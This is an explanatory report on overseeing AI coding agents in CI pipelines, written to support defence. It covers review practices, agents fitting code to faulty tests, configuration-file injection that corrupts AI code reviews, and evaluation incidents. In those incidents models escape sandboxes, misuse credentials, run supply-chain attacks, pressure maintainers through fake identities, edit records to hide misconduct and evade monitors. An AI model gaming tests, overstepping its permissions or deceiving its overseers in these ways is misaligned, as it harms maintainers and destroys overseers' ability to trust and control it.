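This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Developers revert code only after somebody notices a problem, so counting reverts can miss hidden malicious code. The researchers acknowledge that their measures also miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and that the firm is an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories.

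### How people review agents' pull requests

He and colleagues used the company's data to compare AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, attracted about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. These results don't support the conclusion that reviewers check AI-written code less carefully, although human review had become rarer for all pull requests.

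Open-source data suggest the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code from 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author gave it a formal review. The review rate was about 80 percent for pull requests without traceable AI use and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people with low review rates could explain it. The review rate for the study's "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any agent use.

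*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a person and an AI tool produced together closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from people with no ownership of the code they were changing, and projects approved those contributions faster and with less scrutiny than core members' contributions. When people wrote changes alone, outsiders waited longer than core members. The tasks may explain some of this, since a newcomer with an agent may choose small fixes that need little discussion.

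Findings also differ on whether agents' code takes more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference. Their comparison holds the developer constant, which removes one likely source of the gap, but it covers a single company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports that when people get involved in an agent's pull request, they often steer the agent instead of judging the code independently. This effectively makes them co-authors, so their review is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

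### Approval for every change, or by risk

The argument for requiring human approval of every change an agent makes is that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. The attacker Microsoft describes hid the harmful code in a documentation page, where a risk-based rule might have let it through. A universal rule is also easy to enforce and easy for an outsider to verify. Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code among the team, which He and colleagues list as one of its purposes, alongside finding defects.

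A rule that requires approval for every change can only guarantee that somebody clicked the approve button. When the number of approvals without comments doubles and the number of written comments stays flat, reviewers are probably giving each change less attention than they used to, even though some of them read the change carefully and had nothing to add. A project could then approve every change, as the rule requires, with very little review.

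Graded approval saves people's time for the changes that could do the most harm, and vendors have begun to sell it. Since September 2026, an approval from Copilot's automated reviewer has been able to count towards the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own cloud agent. GitHub's documentation for that agent still requires a human to review and merge its work, but the announcement about approvals makes no exception for it. A project that uses both products should test which rule applies.

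Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has an approval agent that will not approve a pull request whose risk score is above a maximum set by the team, according to a copy of its documentation in Tech Dev Notes (2026). A model can assign the score. Teams can add written policies in files named APPROVAL_POLICY.md, and the file closest to the changed code takes priority. These files carry the same danger as CLAUDE.md. If the approval agent read them from the pull request's own branch, a contributor could add a lenient policy next to the code they wanted approved. The policy files need human code owners, and the team has to confirm which branch the agent reads them from.

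A list of file paths is a safer basis than a model's score for deciding which changes need human review. An engineer can read the list and know which changes will skip review, whereas a score depends on how a model responds to text that an attacker may have written. The list should name the paths that may skip review, so that any path its author forgot still goes to a person. Even documentation paths need care, because documentation can contain code that runs in a reader's browser.

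Grading may also save less time than its supporters hope. A team whose volume has grown 2.09 times would have to exempt about 52 percent of its pull requests (1 − 1/2.09) to give each reviewed change as much time as before without increasing total review time. Routine work did not account for most of the growth at the company He and colleagues studied. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the overall rise was 1.8 times. Features rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, while maintenance such as dependency updates and tidying grew only at the same rate as the total. A policy that exempted only routine changes would probably leave reviewers with more than they could read.

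None of these studies compared the two policies directly, so choosing between them requires judgement about a project's risks. A small project that merges a few agent changes a week has little reason to exempt any of them from human review. For a company that merges thousands, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, setting targets for how much review people do and how thorough it is, and monitoring which code humans no longer read.

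A team can also cap how many pull requests its agents may have open at once. This slows the agents somewhat, but the company in the study lost some of their speed anyway, because the time from first commit to merge grew and the queue for substantive review never returned to its earlier pace.

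## What tests and automated review prove about a change

Reviewers who cannot read every change rely on the pipeline and assume that a change probably works if the tests pass. This is reasonable when the change comes from a colleague who understood the bug before fixing it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that as agents take on longer tasks and write more code than anyone can review, the test suite becomes the only oversight left.

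Passing tests are weaker evidence when an agent wrote the change. The agent can usually read the tests, run them repeatedly while it works and edit them, and it may have written some of them. Its training may also have rewarded it for passing tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that training rewards and evaluations often both depend on files the agent controls.

### Three ways to pass

GitHub can show the same green tick whether or not a change fixes the bug. Suppose an online shop undercharges for shipping parcels over 10 kilos, and the project's only test for this checks that shipping a 12-kilo parcel costs $18. A correct change fixes the rate for every parcel over 10 kilos. Another change returns $18 whenever the weight is 12, which passes the test but leaves the price wrong for every other heavy parcel. A third leaves the function alone and either changes the test to match the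 wrong price or edits the workflow so that a failed test no longer stops the run.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues how agents game software tasks. It calls code fitted to the tests "visible-test overfitting", and distinguishes tampering with tests or expected results from tampering with the machinery that runs the tests. An agent can also write overfitted code without trying to cheat, by misunderstanding the task in a way that the tests don't catch.

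Edits to tests and workflows at least appear in the pull request, where a script can flag them. Edits to existing tests and to pipeline configuration also seem less common than one might fear. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) finds that, within a repository, agent-supported pull requests change test code more often than human-written ones. They add more tests but modify and delete fewer existing ones. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites a study by Ghaleb in which agents seldom edited pipeline configuration, and mostly edited GitHub Actions files when they did. Neither result shows whether a particular edit weakened a check.

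New tests help only if they check something. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents. Of those that changed code under test, 49.6 percent also changed tests. When agents supplied both code and tests, the tests increased coverage, the share of code that the test suite executes, in 35.9 percent of Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of Python ones. An agent's tests can also repeat its mistakes. If its code wrongly prices parcels by the pound, its tests will probably expect prices by the pound too.

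### What maintainers do with passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the gap between passing tests and meeting a project's standards for accepting code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives a model a real issue from an open-source Python project and grades its patch by running tests the model cannot see.

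Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of these patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that baseline, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent.

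After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Some rejections were for style or project conventions, and others were because the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue.

The models were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, but METR also helped them by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may well do better. The result still shows that people who know a codebase find faults that its tests miss, even when the agent cannot see those tests.

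### Fitting code to the tests

Measuring deliberate exploitation is difficult because someone usually has to judge whether a pass was earned. Ghosh avoided this by using programming tasks that no legitimate solution could pass. In one version, a single test had an altered expected result that contradicted the task's description. In another, the tests contradicted each other. An agent that passed either version must have departed from the description.

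Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of the 90 tasks with one altered test. Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a task with contradictory tests. Every pass came from code written to fit the faulty test, and no agent's final changes included an edited test, although the rules allowed edits. Checking only for changed test files would therefore have missed all of these passes.

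Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks:

| Sentence added | Tasks passed by cheating (of 60) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet's success on the honest versions of the tasks did not measurably fall, so a team loses little by adding such a sentence. Asking for a final report also helps. In all 55 of the study's cheats where agents were asked to report on their work, they named the special case. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52. A workflow that records only whether the tests passed does not keep this evidence.

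This is one researcher's preprint about short puzzles, and "cheat" is arguably too strong a word for obeying a test that the user supplied. But real projects contain wrong tests, and an agent that writes code to satisfy one without saying so makes the mistake harder to find. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found exploitation in all three commercial agents it tested, and it was much more common on problems with ambiguous descriptions.

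SpecBench measures the same weakness in larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, and the researchers keep back tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden one checks a query that does all three. If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of hidden ones, the gap is

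`Δ = s_val − s_test`

Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap reached 100 points in the worst runs on the largest tasks. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

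Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad, because an agent whose features fail to work together may simply have built a bad program. Either way, the code is worse than the visible test results indicated, so a team deciding whether to merge has the same problem. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because telling an agent not to special-case tests cannot help if it lacks the skill to design a compiler.

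### Working code with security holes

Most tests check that a program does what its users want. A security flaw usually involves something ordinary users never try, so a program can pass every functional test and still be easy to attack.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability and later fixed. An agent gets a description of the feature that doesn't mention security. Tests then check separately whether the feature works and whether the known flaw is present. The best combination of agent and model at the time produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. Naming the relevant kind of flaw in the prompt improved security but lowered the share of tasks with working code by about seven percentage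 points.

Newer models do considerably better. Endor Labs, which sells security software, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. Endor Labs' *Two new models tested, two key takeaways* gives these results:

| Model | Agent | Secure | Works | Share of working patches that are still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 37.4% | 87.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 34.1% | 82.1% | 58.5% |
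| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.4% | 73.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 20.1% | 67.6% | 70.3% |
| Fable 5.0 | Claude Code | 19.6% | 60.3% | 67.6% |

Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that even with Fable 5.1, 57 percent of the patches that passed every functional test left the flaw they were meant to fix exploitable. Some agents also ignored instructions and recovered the real fix from the repository's history, so the company added a check for cheating.

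These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the benchmark includes only features that are easy to get wrong. They also don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the original human-written code had a flaw in every one of these features and would score zero.

Coding agents are more likely to write insecure code when similar code in the project is already insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91 to 42 percent. Warning agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a separate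 set of web applications, where the agent did not need to consult the neighbouring code, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of secure solutions by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbouring code.

A change that looks consistent with the rest of the project provides less assurance if the project has old flaws, because the agent may have copied a missing bounds check along with the project's conventions. Reviewers do not reliably catch such problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security patches often repeated a few weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal (reaching files outside the intended directory). Projects still merged many of these patches, while rejecting others over minor issues.

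### Tests that reject correct work

A failed test doesn't prove that a change is wrong either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of them.

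In 35.5 percent of those tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function by a name that was not in the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. OpenAI also found that the models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, which inflates scores.

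OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16 percent. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The two findings are compatible, because a test can be too strict and still be right to reject a particular patch.

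OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken. The reviews differed most over tests that covered too little to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose inadequate coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

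Developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular change, which OpenAI says is why they are too strict. Tests in ordinary projects are written the same way. In a pipeline, an overly strict test can delay good work, and an agent told to make the tests pass may change a correct solution to fit it. A workflow should therefore let the agent stop and report that a test looks wrong.

### AI reviewers as evidence

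Many teams, including the company that He and colleagues studied, add a second model to review the change. The usefulness of this review depends on how often it catches real faults and how often it raises false alarms.

Ghosh had Sonnet 5.5 judge whether runs had cheated. It caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Those five flags had some basis, since three of the agents had bent their code to fit a faulty test and the other two had tried to install a package without network access. The judge caught just as many cheats when it read only the agent's final report, in which every cheating agent had admitted to writing a special case. The result is impressive, but detecting one plain kind of cheating is much easier than finding an unknown bug in a large change.

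Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the security flaw they had introduced in 69.9 percent of cases on average. A separate review step can therefore be worthwhile even with the same model. The study tested only flawed code, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate.

By a rough calculation, about 31 percent of the changes that pass review could still be flawed. Suppose 57 of 100 changes contain a flaw, as in Endor Labs' result for Fable 5.1, and a reviewer catches 70 percent of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. The reviewer then passes about 17 flawed changes and 39 sound ones. The 10 percent is an assumption, but even with no false alarms the flawed share would be 28 percent.

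If only 5 in 100 changes are flawed, fewer than 2 percent of the changes the same reviewer passes are flawed. But nearly three quarters of its warnings are false, and developers may start to ignore them. A team therefore needs both rates, measured on its own kind of code, before it treats a clean review as evidence.

### When the contribution changes its own review

Those rates also assume that the author of the change cannot influence the reviewer. Isbarov and colleagues tested a case where the author can. They opened a pull request with a realistic security module that contained a planted weakness, and Claude flagged the weakness in the baseline run. They then added a guidance file to the pull request to narrow the scope of the review, an instance of configuration-file injection. Claude described the weak code as properly handled and commented only on matters unrelated to security.

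The altered review looked ordinary. It contained comments on real issues, and nothing in it would have warned a maintainer that the reviewer had skipped the most important part. In the earlier comparison of nine models, two of the newer ones resisted such files.

A common safeguard is to let the AI reviewer comment on changes but not approve or merge them. A fooled reviewer then cannot merge a change by itself, but its review can still mislead the person who decides. If the maintainer uses AI reviews to choose which changes to check closely, a false clean result can lead them to merge a planted flaw without a close check.

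Isbarov and colleagues compared this safeguard with several others on five ordinary review tasks and nine attacks. Four attacks were attempts to corrupt the review, and the rest were attempts to steal credentials or run up costs.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) | Successful attacks (of 9) | Corrupted reviews among them (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Do not save the job token on disk | 5 | 6 | 4 |
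| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Limit the reviewer to advice | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Review only trusted authors' changes | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the reviewer's tools does not protect the review, because the attack succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention something, which requires no tool. Removing Markdown files works better but also removes the project's genuine guidance, which could be restored from the base branch. Reviewing only trusted authors' changes stopped every attack in this set, but only because outsiders' changes got no automated review.

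### Evidence the agent cannot alter

An independent check has to run outside the agent's control, so that the agent cannot edit the check, its settings or its recorded result. A reviewer can then give the result some weight without trusting the agent that wrote the change.

The natural first check is to run **protected tests**, which the pull request cannot modify. After the agent finishes, a separate job on a fresh machine copies the existing tests from the base branch and runs them on the change. The workflow that defines this job also has to come from somewhere the pull request cannot modify. New features need new tests, so a person should separately approve changes to the protected tests. The job should hold no valuable credentials, because it still runs the agent's code.

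Some tests should also stay hidden from the agent, perhaps in another repository. In SpecBench, agents with almost identical scores on visible tests had very different scores on hidden ones. However, if the workflow returns detailed failures from the hidden tests, the agent can fit its code to those too. The OpenAI audits also suggest that hidden tests should check only behaviour that the task description requires.

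Protecting the files is not enough when the tests and the code run in the same process. Ghosh notes that agents in earlier experiments redefined what "equal" meant so that the tests' comparisons succeeded. Running the program separately and checking its responses from outside prevents this. Sun and colleagues tested their web applications this way, through the interface users would have.

**Static analysis** examines code for suspicious patterns without running it. It works well for recurring weaknesses such as injection, and a persuasive comment in the code will not change its rules. But many analysers let programmers suppress a warning with a special comment, so the pipeline should report any suppressions that the agent adds. Static analysis is also poor at finding missing permission checks, because the analyser cannot infer who should have access. Ghosh tested a simple rule that looks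 for values copied from the tests into the solution. It caught 20 of 44 cheats and flagged none of 202 honest runs, so a warning deserved attention, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that a run was honest.

**Dependency checks** compare the outside packages that a change adds or updates with databases of known vulnerabilities. They matter for agents because a model may suggest an outdated package or invent a plausible package name that an attacker could register. A new malicious package will not be in any database yet, so a person should approve each new dependency.

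**Mutation testing** checks the tests themselves. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version. In the shipping example, it might change "over 10 kilos" to "10 kilos or more". If every test still passes, none of them checks a parcel of exactly 10 kilos. The usual score is

`mutation score = faults detected / (faults planted − faults that make no difference)`

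A mutation score shows whether the tests would fail if a line contained a mistake, while coverage shows only that they executed the line. The score is therefore useful for checking tests that an agent wrote. Mutation testing is slow because each planted fault may need another test run, but a team can limit it to the lines that changed. A high score doesn't show that the program is right, since the tests may require a wrong result, such as an incorrect price.

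**Staged release** provides evidence after the merge. The team sends the new version to a small share of users, compares its errors with the old version's, and rolls back if something goes wrong. If a fault affects a fraction q of requests and the requests are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is `1 − (1 − q)ⁿ`. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 30,000 requests.

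The agent should have no access to the monitoring rules or the decision to proceed with the release. Even then, staged release works mainly for faults that ordinary use reveals. A security hole may cause no errors until somebody attacks it, and returning to the old version does not recover stolen data. Staged release protects library authors even less, because other projects may already have copied the faulty version into their own builds.

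## When an agent exceeds its task without an attacker

An agent can take an unauthorised step even when no attacker has planted text for it to read, usually because the step helps it finish its task. Checking who started the run doesn't prevent this, since a maintainer may have started it for a good reason, and neither does filtering out strangers' text, since there may be none.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a test of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions ask participants to submit results as a GitHub pull request, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given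 up when the sandbox blocked outside access. This one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then opened the pull request.

This resembles prompt injection, since the model gave something it had read priority over its operator's instruction. But the benchmark's organisers wrote their instructions in good faith, for anyone taking part. Many repositories have a similar guide for contributors, and a filter based on the author's standing would let such a guide through because the maintainers wrote it.

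### Why pipelines leave room for it

Teams often give a pipeline agent hours to work, access to real services, and a token with more permissions than the task needs, then judge the run by whether a check passes. An agent trying to make the check pass may alter a test inside the repository, but it may also act outside the repository. For example, if a deployment check fails because the agent lacks a permission, the agent might search the runner, find a broader credential left by an earlier step, and use it. Nobody has deceived the agent in this case, and engineers run the same commands every day.

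OpenAI saw this kind of behaviour when it simulated its own coding work by running GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. In another, it extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

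That is about six flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol. A small project might never see one. A company that starts 10,000 Astra runs a week would see about six in that time if its work resembled OpenAI's, though flags can be wrong and problems can go unflagged.

### 122 runs with the internet open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found far more serious behaviour in one of its own evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks and retrieve protected data. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

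In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, submitted the code in a pull request, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

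Sol's actions were milder, but its task required none of them. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet.

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the task seemed impossible without going out of scope. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent also went out of scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

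These runs are a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. Projects don't tell their triage agents to break into networks, and commercially available models normally have their safeguards on. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely this behavior is in other settings. It also could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

In October, AISI tested whether that understanding would have mattered. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, so a warning in the prompt is a weak control, at least for this model.

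*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports a separate analysis in which Anthropic replayed the run with the safeguards off, starting from a moment when it had already gone wrong. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. Because the replays started at that moment, 83 percent is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would reach it.

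### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation and again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI then changed the prompt to restrict the agent to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

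These results seem to contradict the simulated Codex tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites those tasks when it describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI used its own staff's coding work while AISI looked for one severe kind of misconduct. The rate of completed attacks also depends on skill, not just willingness, so a more capable model may finish attacks that an older one would have failed to complete. The Codex tasks are closer to what a pipeline agent does, but OpenAI was grading its own model.

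Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Unattended workflows have the same problem, because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. The workflow should automatically refuse permission, or stop and leave the question for a person.

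### What an investigator can learn from the logs

GitHub's Agentic Workflows product keeps logs at each point where the agent's container meets something else, and GitHub says engineers can combine them to reconstruct what happened. Each has gaps:

| Where the log is kept | What it can establish | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Which outside addresses the agent tried to reach, and when | The contents of encrypted traffic |
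| Model proxy | When the agent called its model, with details of each request and response | The full text, if the proxy stores only metadata |
| Tool gateway | Which tools the agent called | Shell commands, which do not pass through the gateway |
| Agent's container | Sensitive actions such as reading environment variables | Anything the engineers did not think to record |

Suppose an agent finds a credential in a file and uses it in a script. The firewall might log only a connection to a permitted address, and the gateway might log nothing. An investigator could not tell where the credential came from unless the container's log included the file access.

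A model's recorded reasoning can help explain a strange action, but it is not always reliable evidence. In one OpenAI case, the model wrote openly that it was working around a security scanner. AISI found that Mythos 5's reasoning justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that real targets were simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. An agent may therefore have broken the rules even if its reasoning looks innocent.

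The agent must not be able to change these records. An agent that edits its own pull request comments, as one did in the AISI case, could also edit a log file in its workspace. GitHub discards each hosted runner after its job, so logs stored only on the runner are lost. The workflow should send logs to separate storage while the agent is still running.

Stored transcripts also let a team search for earlier cases once it knows what to look for. After Claude models reached the open internet in evaluations that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

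### Why public logs leak secrets

Detailed logs are dangerous to publish. Anyone signed in to GitHub can read the workflow logs of a public repository, and an agent's log may include the contents of every file the agent opened and the output of every command it ran. GitHub masks registered secrets, but it may miss a password in a configuration file or a temporary credential that a program created during the run. Even without an attacker, an agent that prints its settings to find out why a login failed can publish a working password.

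Other agents can read such leaks too. GitHub lists workflow logs among the places where a misled agent could find credentials, and Sol used a token that another agent had left in public. A public project should publish a short summary of each run and keep the full logs in private storage that only incident investigators can access. If a secret appears in a public log, the team has to revoke the credential even if it deletes the log, because somebody may have already copied it.

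### Alerts on sequences of actions

Many controls judge each action separately, so an agent can get past them through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's long-running model did this while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked an attempt because it contained a credential, the model disguised the credential and tried again.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, but gives no figures. It judged all the failures they missed to be low severity. One was a command that would have killed every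 process the model had permission to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. A team whose agent shares a build server with other jobs might consider that miss more severe.

Fixed rules can catch some sequences without a model. In both of OpenAI's cases, the model kept working after a control had blocked it. A pipeline can count refusals from the firewall and the tool gateway and end the run after a set number. Ordinary builds also try to reach blocked addresses, so some false alarms are likely, and the team should set the threshold from the logs of normal runs. A rule could also flag a run that reads a credential file and then contacts an address it has never used before.

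Somebody has to receive the alert. OpenAI's internal monitoring system, for example, alerts people who can stop the work. In an unattended pipeline, the safest automatic response is to end the run and hold any staged writes until a person has reviewed them.

### Limits on a run and a way to stop them all

GitHub stops a job on its own runners after six hours, which is far more time than most agents need. If labelling an issue normally takes two minutes, the workflow's author can set the limit to ten. A half-hour limit would have ended OpenAI's speedrun test before the model got out of the sandbox, but it would also have ruled out the long research task that OpenAI wanted the model to do. A cap on turns also limits how much an agent can do, but one turn can start a script that runs for hours, so a workflow needs both limits.

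Limits on individual runs do not limit what a series of runs can do together. In the AISI evaluation, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A project can also cap the number of runs per day and total spending on the model.

AISI ended all its evaluation runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation. The unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that can block such actions and is tightening controls on internet access.

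To stop agents across a GitHub organisation, an administrator should first disable the workflows that start them, because a new comment could otherwise trigger another run, and then cancel the runs in progress. Steps set to always run will run even after a cancellation, so a step that publishes the agent's work should not be set that way. Job tokens then expire by themselves, but someone has to revoke model keys and signing keys. Suspending the agent's GitHub App cuts off its access to the organisation's repositories.

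The agent's token should not allow it to manage workflows, or it could turn disabled workflows back on. The team should also practise the whole procedure, because an administrator who has to look up where each key came from will lose time.

### What rollback can undo

Git makes it easy to reverse a bad commit if the team can find it. Linking each commit to the run that produced it helps, because an agent that exceeded its task once may have made other changes in the same run. The team also has to clear any caches the run could write to and check for accounts or access tokens that the agent created. The firewall log can show which outside services to ask about these. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, and it contacted other affected parties itself.

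Changes outside the repository are harder to reverse. Restoring an old version of a program does not restore records that the new version deleted from a database, so data that an agent can change needs a recent backup that the agent cannot alter. Published information may be impossible to take back. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request its model had opened for the speedrun, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which found the pull request, built on it and credited it.

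## Testing a pipeline agent and reading the results

A team should attack its own workflow before giving an agent real credentials, because it cannot undo everything the agent does. Whether an attack works depends on the model, the harness, the runner and GitHub's rules for starting jobs, so the most informative test runs all of them together. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run such tests.

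### A test on real infrastructure

The tester chooses a workflow, a scenario (a task, with or without an attack) and a way to evaluate the outcome. GitInject copies the workflow file, some source code and any secrets the workflow needs into a temporary public repository. If the scenario includes an attack, GitInject places the hostile text in a pull request, an issue or a file. It then opens the pull request or issue through GitHub's interface, so GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any project. When the run finishes, GitInject downloads the logs, evaluates the outcome and deletes the repository so nothing carries over to the next run.

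For most attacks, a script judges the result by checking the state of the repository, for example whether a comment containing the token appeared. The script doesn't interpret the attacker's text as instructions, so a successful injection can't also manipulate the script. A corrupted review leaves no such trace, so a Gemini model compares it with a written rubric, and the researchers checked by hand every verdict they reported. They also ran the review without the attack to confirm that the reviewer normally finds the flaw, because otherwise they could mistake a poor reviewer for a successful attack.

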